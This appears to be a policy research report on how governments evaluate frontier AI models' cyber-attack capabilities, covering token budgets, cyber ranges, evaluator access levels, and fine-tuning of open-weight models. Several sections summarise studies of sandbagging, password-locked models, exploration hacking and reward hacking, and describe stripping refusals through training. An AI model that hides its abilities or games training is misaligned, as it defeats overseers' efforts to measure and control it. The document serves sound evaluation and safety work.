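For now, a small error in the measured success rate changes the estimate a lot. If the true rate at 50 million tokens were 33%, the estimate would fall to about 350 million tokens, and if it were 27%, it would rise to about 1.4 billion. A small test could easily be off by three points. The straight line must also flatten eventually, because it passes 100% at around 400 billion tokens, and it may flatten much sooner if the model gets stuck or the remaining tasks are too hard for it.

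The line can also hide jumps, because the success rate on one long task may stay at zero up to some budget and then climb quickly. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A curve based only on complete break-ins would have been zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, and extrapolating from it would have suggested that the models couldn't complete the break-in.

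### When to stop spending

Irregular proposed cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, as a guide. The figure is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which cost per success is lowest, and both organisations found the expected dip on their difficult tasks.

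The same illustration shows a weakness in using this as a stopping rule. Suppose every attempt uses its whole budget, at \$1.20 per million tokens (\$60 for 50 million). A success then costs \$48 with a 2-million-token budget and \$200 with 50 million. If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget between those points, the cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would miss most of what the model can do. Using only hard tasks moves this minimum to a larger budget, since small budgets yield no successes on them, but the result then depends on which tasks the evaluator counts as hard.

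Cost per success is a good measure for a criminal group that can choose among many victims and wants the cheapest break-in. A foreign state that wants one particular network would keep paying well beyond the point where cost per success is lowest. To find a model's ceiling, evaluators need to know whether its success rate has levelled off as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues treat the curve as close to flat when, over the last doubling of tokens, the success rate rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. By that test, all ten models they examined on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" by similarly checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve new tasks.

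### The price of a test campaign

A single run is cheap, but an evaluator needs many. The estimate below, for one model, assumes five attempts at each of 71 scored tasks, as in AISI's data. It also assumes that the team first tunes its scaffold by trying 20 versions on 50 other tasks. The low figures use AISI's average of \$10 a run and the high ones use \$60. For the cyber range, the low figure is about \$80, the cost of the 100 million tokens in Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones, according to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026). The high figure is five times that, because Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token.

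| Stage | Runs | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning: 20 scaffold versions, 50 tasks, one attempt each | 1,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Scoring: 71 tasks, five attempts each | 355 | $3,550 | $21,300 |
| Cyber range: ten attempts | 10 | $800 | $4,000 |
| Total | 1,365 | $14,350 | $85,300 |

Testing ten models a year would cost between about \$140,000 and \$850,000. For a single model with five times the token price, the high estimate could exceed \$400,000, assuming every run costs as much as the most expensive one.

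Tuning takes most of the money here, and a hurried team could skip it and still publish a score. A team could also save money by making fewer attempts, but this weakens negative results in particular. Even if attempts are independent, a model with a 45% chance of success on each one fails all five about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 straight failures. Doing that for all 71 tasks would take about 4,200 runs per model, or about \$250,000 at \$60 per run. Few evaluators would need this many runs for every task, but they may be worth doing for the handful of tasks whose results would change a decision.

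### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Of these examples, AISI's cyber ranges come closest to a realistic test. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, though AISI later gave a figure of 20. The researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Attackers can therefore partly make up for a lack of expertise by spending more on tokens,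 so a test with a small token budget may miss capabilities that even an unskilled attacker could elicit.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version and found that its progress levelled off before that limit, at an average that was high but short of finishing the range. AISI would therefore have learned more from a larger token budget for the earlier version than for the newer one.

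AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted way in, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost \$168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with \$429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about \$50 of tokens.

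The models had an easier task because AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the test began as if an attacker already had a foothold. But they had no login credentials or internet access. The range was also smaller than most company networks, which meant fewer ways in but less to search. The result is strong evidence that these models can take over a hardened network from the inside, and much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside or stay unnoticed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but its result is only a lower bound on its ability, since AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

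### Whether money for tokens is the limit

At the median price, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy cost about $7,000. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The next range has to be harder, and building it will take more than a budget for tokens.

Skilled staff time can also cost more than tokens. AISI spent under £1,000 in total on tokens in a security test of its own systems. Having a model analyse source code was easy to set up but became the most labour-intensive method, because experienced engineers had to work out which of the model's reports were important.

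Testing time is also limited. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. With more money, evaluators can run more attempts in parallel, but they can shorten a single attempt only if the money buys faster service from the developer. Opus 4.6 took around ten hours to use 100 million tokens. At that speed, the 650-million-token attempt in the worked example would take about 65 hours, leaving too little of a four-day window to study the failure, improve the scaffold and run it again.

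Token costs, then, aren't the main obstacle to government testing at today's budgets, but week-long tasks could change that. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used as many as a billion tokens in an attempt. At \$1.20 per million tokens, such an attempt costs \$1,200, and five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost more than \$400,000. Falling token prices would lower costs for testers, but also for attackers.

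### Hardware for fine-tuning

All these figures are for running a finished model, usually on the developer's computers, and fine-tuning needs different resources. A common way to update every parameter uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter and the running calculations used to adjust it. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, or at least 200 processors with 80 gigabytes each, plus memory for the training examples. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged need much less.

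Britain has public hardware on that scale. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 processors with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, so a job of that size would need about 3% of the machine. The government promised AISI priority access in 2023, although researchers across the country also use it. American testers' access to similar hardware is less clear. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, set up a national-security testing taskforce that included the Department of Energy's national laboratories. These laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, but their membership doesn't guarantee the taskforce time on them. Neither government can fine-tune a closed model on its own processors unless the developer hands over the parameters.

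## What access to a closed model evaluators need

A developer can let evaluators fine-tune a closed model or study its internal workings while the parameters stay on the developer's computers. Each additional level of access lets evaluators rule out another explanation for a failed test.

### From ordinary queries to full weights

Evaluators who can use a closed model only through its public service can't easily tell whether its attack on a practice server failed because the model lacked the ability, refused or was blocked by a filter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests can leave too few attempts for a statistically sound result. These evaluators also can't start until the model is on the market.

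Testing a version of the model with reduced safeguards lets evaluators rule out refusals and filters as explanations for a failed test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* says prompting such a model is convenient because developers can use the same version to test many capabilities. But if the model still fails at a task, such as attacking a server, evaluators don't know how close it came to succeeding.

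Reading a model's reasoning can help evaluators work out why it failed a task. Many models write out their working before they answer, but developers often hide the raw text from customers. An evaluator who can read it might see that the model found a weakness in a server and then mistyped a command, which a better scaffold could fix. The evaluator might also see that the model decided not to try.

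Fine-tuning through the developer's interface shows whether a little training turns failures into successes. The interface may also return log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer to a multiple-choice question one time in a thousand. An evaluator can read that figure from the log-probabilities, but without them would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

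Evaluators with a model's full weights can record its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), switch off parts of the network, and train it towards any goal they choose. A developer can offer much of this through an interface too, but a government that holds the weights can also run the model in its own secure facility and continue testing if relations with the developer break down.

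### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things that evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They sort combinations of the three into levels, AL1 to AL3, and match these to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Signatories have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate".

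| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Queries before release, versions without refusals or filters, visible reasoning | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluators' data, log-probabilities, filter responses | AL2 plus activations and other internals, training towards custom goals, direct access to filters |
| Information | Standing instructions, available tools, topics in the training data, how well safeguards perform | AL1 plus settings used in deployment, a detailed account of the developer's test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, scaffold design |
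| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| When it might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, where release depends on the result |

Information can change how evaluators interpret a result. For example, if they know the instructions the developer gives the model before each user's request, they can check whether one of those instructions caused the model to fail to answer a dangerous question.

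Time is often what evaluators lack most. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI had only four days with the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new tests or scaffolds, or repeat runs that went wrong. The code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, which would just fit into the 30-day window in the June 2026 US order. Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for less time, since evaluators can get a precise estimate from fewer attempts, but fine-tuning adds work.

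Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the code using their own interpretation of public information, and they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. A single label can also mislead, because a four-day test with fine-tuning would meet AL2 on model access but fall short of AL1 on time. Evaluators would do better to report the three dimensions separately.

### How fine-tuning brings out an ability

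In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators train the model on tasks paired with correct answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more likely. If the model already has the skills the tasks require, a small adjustment can be enough, because the model only has to start using those skills on this kind of task.

To measure how well an elicitation method works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they know in advance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

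On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations on one set of problems also unlocked other sets, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Demonstrations that were often wrong led to lower scores, no matter how many the researchers used. Evaluators could run into this problem if a model is better at a task than the people writing the demonstrations.

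When nobody can write a good demonstration, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In one common method, the weight that training gives to attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and the spread of the scores in its group. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only about a 1.6% chance of a success in a group of 16. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could still recover most of the hidden performance if they first trained the model on demonstrations of reasonable quality.

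A model could cause the same failure deliberately by withholding its ability during training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do this and found that reward-based training could then fail to bring out the ability, while training on demonstrations recovered it quickly. Evaluators therefore need an interface that accepts their own demonstrations as well as a reward.

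### AISI's auditing game

These experiments tested recovery, and the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test that AISI ran with Anthropic and the AI safety research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those two. To mislead the blue team, the red team could give the other three models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

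In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals, but it couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly suspected all three honest models and missed Cedar, a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model. Reading Cedar's visible reasoning didn't help, because its transcripts contained nothing incriminating.

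The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, this time with the option to fine-tune. For each test, it took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. This exposed Cedar, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, which use tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training on tasks of that kind. Analysis after the game showed that training on one capture-the-flag demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

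One demonstration of the right task was enough to recover the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers, but the blue team still lost. Honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a set of science questions, so a large gain didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A government that wants to know the most a model can do can tolerate this, because it needs the score after training, regardless of why the earlier score was low.

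The demonstration had to come from the right task. Training on a science question raised Cedar's capture-the-flag score by 17 points, but training on other tasks didn't raise Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't improve either sandbagger. A reduced-safeguard model could therefore answer every request and still hide an ability.

The evidence for fine-tuning is limited because both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and an artificial lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises naturally. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which makes the gains look somewhat larger.

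Evaluators with access to a model's internals have another way to look for sandbagging. In the first phase, the blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result, partly because double negatives set off the probes in other models.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used model internals to recover the ability itself. It studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in four open-weight models. Each model answered the same 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once honestly and once with a prompt that encouraged wrong answers. When the models sandbagged, groups of heads that normally varied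 together did so less.

Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the small share of heads whose links to their group had weakened most. On average, this recovered more of the lost accuracy than switching off randomly chosen heads, for all four models and all four ways of grouping the heads. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. The size of the recovery varied by model. The method also requires an honest run for comparison, which evaluators can't be sure of getting from a model that sandbags on its own initiative.

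### Abilities drawn out and abilities newly taught

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which makes the higher score weaker evidence of what the model could do before. One test in AISI's game was tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent that always played the same moves. After training on one winning game, most of the models won almost every time because they could repeat it. Oak's capture-the-flag result is less clear. One demonstration raised its score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain went beyond what Oak had been withholding.

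Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the difference matters for safety because an attacker with few resources may need little data or compute to bring out an ability that a model already has. Teaching the model a new ability takes more information, so the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Scores before training can't separate the two cases, because a model may fail equally badly in both. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the gain from training can't separate them by itself either, since the training examples may, for instance, come from a stronger model and carry new knowledge.

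Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs during training. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's prediction error, in bits, on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average error on new examples.

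Two hypothetical models both start with an error of 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5. The first model's error drops to 0.5 after a single example and stays there, so its EDL is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$ bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, and its error averages 1.25 bits above the final level, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. Training probably drew out an ability the first model already had and taught the second something new. The sign of a hidden ability is a low EDL together with a large improvement. A low EDL alone isn't enough, because a model trained on random answers learns nothing and also has an EDL near zero.

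Experiments support this. *Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families and types of task, bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Such models typically have billions of parameters.

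Evaluators can train the model on a handful of demonstrations, score it on different tasks, and check whether the improvement came almost immediately. Calculating EDL requires only the model's errors during training and on new examples. A developer could return these through a fine-tuning interface without revealing any parameters.

The answer matters more for some attackers than for others. A state with stolen weights can train the model to draw out existing abilities or teach new ones, so evaluators should count either kind of gain and note how much data it took. An attacker limited to the public service can do neither kind of training, so the concern is abilities the model already has, which an unusual prompt might draw out.

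### What governments get

CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover models before and after release, as well as joint research. They allow classified testing, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which suggests that they don't always do so. Its announcement doesn't mention visible reasoning, fine-tuning or weights.

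Developers have also shared details of their safeguards, which helps most with safeguard tests. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and the predecessor of CAISI several versions of their filters, along with information such as known vulnerabilities and the scores that the filters assigned.

The public record doesn't establish that any government has fine-tuning access to a closed frontier model. AISI wrote in its trends report that it often had no access to fine-tuning services, so it may sometimes have had it. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's provision of fine-tuning on custom data in 2023 as a precedent, but don't say that a government used it. They also wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model. A classified arrangement could exist, for example at the NSA. As far as outsiders can tell,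 though, governments test closed frontier models without fine-tuning, the method that worked best in AISI's own experiment.

### The disputes over Mythos

Even basic access has proved unreliable. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations, but not to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure such as banks and power plants. IFP, a US think tank, noted that CISA still lacked access weeks after the release, though Axios reported that Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model's capabilities. CISA's main job is defence, so this doesn't show that anyone tested the model badly. But the June order made CISA one of the offices that the NSA's director consults about which models count as covered, and it will struggle to advise on models it can't use.

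The NSA kept its own access through one dispute, then lost part of it in another. In April it was using Mythos Preview even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The 12 June order on foreign nationals then led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Commerce Department's letter required a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. The ban applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

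Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of the article's sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official, quoted second-hand, said the NSA's red teams had lost access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. The teams had been using Mythos to test the security of internal networks.

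By 27 June, Anthropic had won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), and the administration later lifted the restrictions. The interruption was short, but an order about foreigners had cut off an American intelligence agency. An exemption for government testers might have prevented this, as might a copy of the model on the NSA's own computers. A legal power to demand access from Anthropic wouldn't have, because the government itself had imposed the block.

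### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Charnock and colleagues set out several reasons for developers to limit evaluators' access. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat those filters, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Longer tests also take up staff time and can delay a release.

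Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Developers can give evaluators access to some of a model's internals through an interface while keeping the parameters on their own servers, and evaluators can do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. Temporary accounts and activity logs limit what an evaluator can take away, and non-disclosure agreements deter leaks. Developers can save staff time by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and by following a common standard instead of negotiating each test from scratch. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is "clearly within reach".

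Their argument is strongest when the concern is theft of the weights. An interface protects other secrets less well, because evaluators could work out the model's design from the log-probabilities it returns. The developer would have to limit and log requests for log-probabilities, or trust the evaluator. Keeping a copy of the weights in a government facility would be riskier than providing an interface, since it would give spies a second place to steal them from.

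Fine-tuning a model through a developer's interface also requires a government to send its demonstrations to the developer's computers, and some of the most useful ones for weapons or intrusion may be classified. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even its owner can't read, could in principle hide the demonstrations from the developer and the model's weights from the government. But Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy tools need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all the parties to be online at the same time.

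## Testing open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these obstacles disappear. A government evaluator can do any of this work in its own facility, even training the model on classified examples, without asking the developer for anything.

Attackers gain the same freedom. AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, explains that monitoring, filters and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Users can often undo refusal training too, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. A government that finds a closed model dangerous can press the developer to restrict it, but after an open release it can do little except tell defenders what to expect.

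Testing is therefore most useful before the weights are released, but evaluators still need the developer's help at that point. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISSI (then called CAISI) published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

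### The engineering skills

Testers of an open-weight model have to install it on suitable hardware and check that it works, which the developer's engineers have already done for a closed model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each before processing any text. Engineers have to split the model across those processors and keep them working together. Updating every parameter by the common method described earlier would take about 560 of these processors.

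Mistakes in setting up an open-weight model can make it look weaker than it is. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISSI tested a compressed version of the model that stores parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. The centre then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had lowered the results. Scores on mathematics tests also depended on the prompt format, and were 5–10% lower without one that Z.ai supplied.

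Reinforcement learning also needs a large set of practice tasks and a grader that the model can't fool. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when Z.ai developed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, it needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and scored the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also had to look for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a loophole without doing the task.

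The training run needs its own specialists. Attempts at long tasks finish at different times, and processors sit idle if the software waits for the slowest attempt. Z.ai avoided this by training on attempts one at a time, and it cut long records of attempts into condensed segments that the model could learn from. Someone also has to notice if training has stalled or damaged the model's general abilities.

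Prompting experience teaches people how a working model responds to instructions and helps them spot signs of a bad scaffold in transcripts. It doesn't teach them to run a model across dozens of processors or to design a reward. A team with only that experience could download Kimi K3 and get a low score without knowing whether the model, the compression or the serving software caused it.

### The July 2026 assessments

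AISI's July comparison covered GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each, AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require at least ten years of security experience. AISI allowed five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty.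 V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is small, but each open-weight model matched the same closed models when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens. The budget therefore affects the models' absolute scores more than it affects the lag between open-weight and closed models.

The open-weight models did worse on long attacks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading model in cyber skills even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they couldn't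 sustain a long plan.

Open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, 100 million tokens on the range cost about \$85 with either Opus model, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost \$15.17 per task compared with \$6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost \$12.50 compared with \$0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI didn't run the open models through their developers, so real costs may differ. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the range with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. This would partly make up for a lower success rate on tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes solve.

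CAISSI finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It combined results from several benchmarks by giving each model an ability $\theta_i$ and each task a difficulty $\delta_j$, and fitting both to the data so that the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

This lets it compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, as it was on AISI's short tasks. Its overall ability, which also covers software, science and mathematics, was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

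The two bodies therefore agree where they measured similar things. AISI's seven-month figure comes from long attacks on simulated networks, which CAISI's assessment didn't include. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, which is compatible with a four-month lag because those models had improved so fast. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, while Mythos Preview, only about two months older, scored 57.2%.

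Neither body reports fine-tuning the models. AISI says it didn't tailor its elicitation to them and that its results probably underestimate their maximum ability "slightly". CAISSI used a standard agent from the Inspect software, with at most 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, and didn't test a version of the model with its refusals removed. Refusals probably did little to lower GLM-5.2's scores on the exploit tasks, since it refused none of the ten that CAISSI checked for refusals. The larger uncertainty is how much further training would have improved the model's results.

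### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI tried to answer that question about its own gpt-oss model before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) first describes the attacker OpenAI wanted to imitate. This attacker has good machine-learning skills, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

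The researchers then trained the larger gpt-oss model as such an attacker might. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero. With a little adjustment, the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. To stop the model from looking up answers, they blocked every website they could find that contained solutions.

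Training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but it scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests and remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols. Training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional challenges rose within the margin of error, and neither the original nor the trained model completed any cyber range without hints. Most failures came from problems such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach, and had little to do with security knowledge.

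According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a company committee reviewed the work and concluded that even the trained versions stayed below the "High" risk threshold. OpenAI then released the model.

The method is a good template for governments because it starts from a defined attacker, removes refusals before measuring ability, and keeps the final tasks out of training. It also has weaknesses that a government team could fix. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that their training dataset was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so their comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its rivals and doesn't show how dangerous those rivals could be after fine-tuning.

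Governments should be more careful when judging whether a release adds much to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level of capability without any single release looking like a large step. Evaluators therefore have to measure a model's absolute capability as well as how it differs from existing models.

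Later work has extended parts of this approach. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to specialised biology models and likewise assumes that adversaries will fine-tune them. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues, so a defence that survives a short test may fail against an attacker who trains for longer.

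Running such tests at even the low end of the attacker's budget would cost \$1 million in computing per model, compared with at most about \$85,000 for the token-based campaign costed earlier.

### How much further training can add

Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, suggests that the gpt-oss result is a poor guide to newer models. It came out in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text, because both versions have the same base model. The table gives Z.ai's own measurements.

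| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym (finding flaws in source code) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (869 exploit tasks) | 39 solved | 130 solved |

Z.ai and CAISSI used different scaffolds, but their ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differ by only three points, so it is reasonable to compare GLM-5.3's 54.4% with the 57.2% that CAISSI measured for Mythos Preview. On this benchmark, two months of further work took the model from well behind Mythos Preview to nearly level with it.

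Most attackers couldn't repeat this, because Z.ai had a large team that already knew the model and a training system built for it. Someone who only removes the refusals and improves the scaffold might improve the model's performance only "slightly", as AISI put it. A foreign state could employ people as capable as Z.ai's, so the July scores may understate what it could achieve on the hardest exploit tasks by a factor of two or more. Wallace and colleagues probably saw a small gain because they started with a weaker model and trained it on a narrow set of tasks. Only a training run on the current model can show where a particular attacker would fall between these results.

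### The lag as a warning period

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, testing today's best closed model also forecasts what anyone will be able to download in about half a year. Until then, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses.

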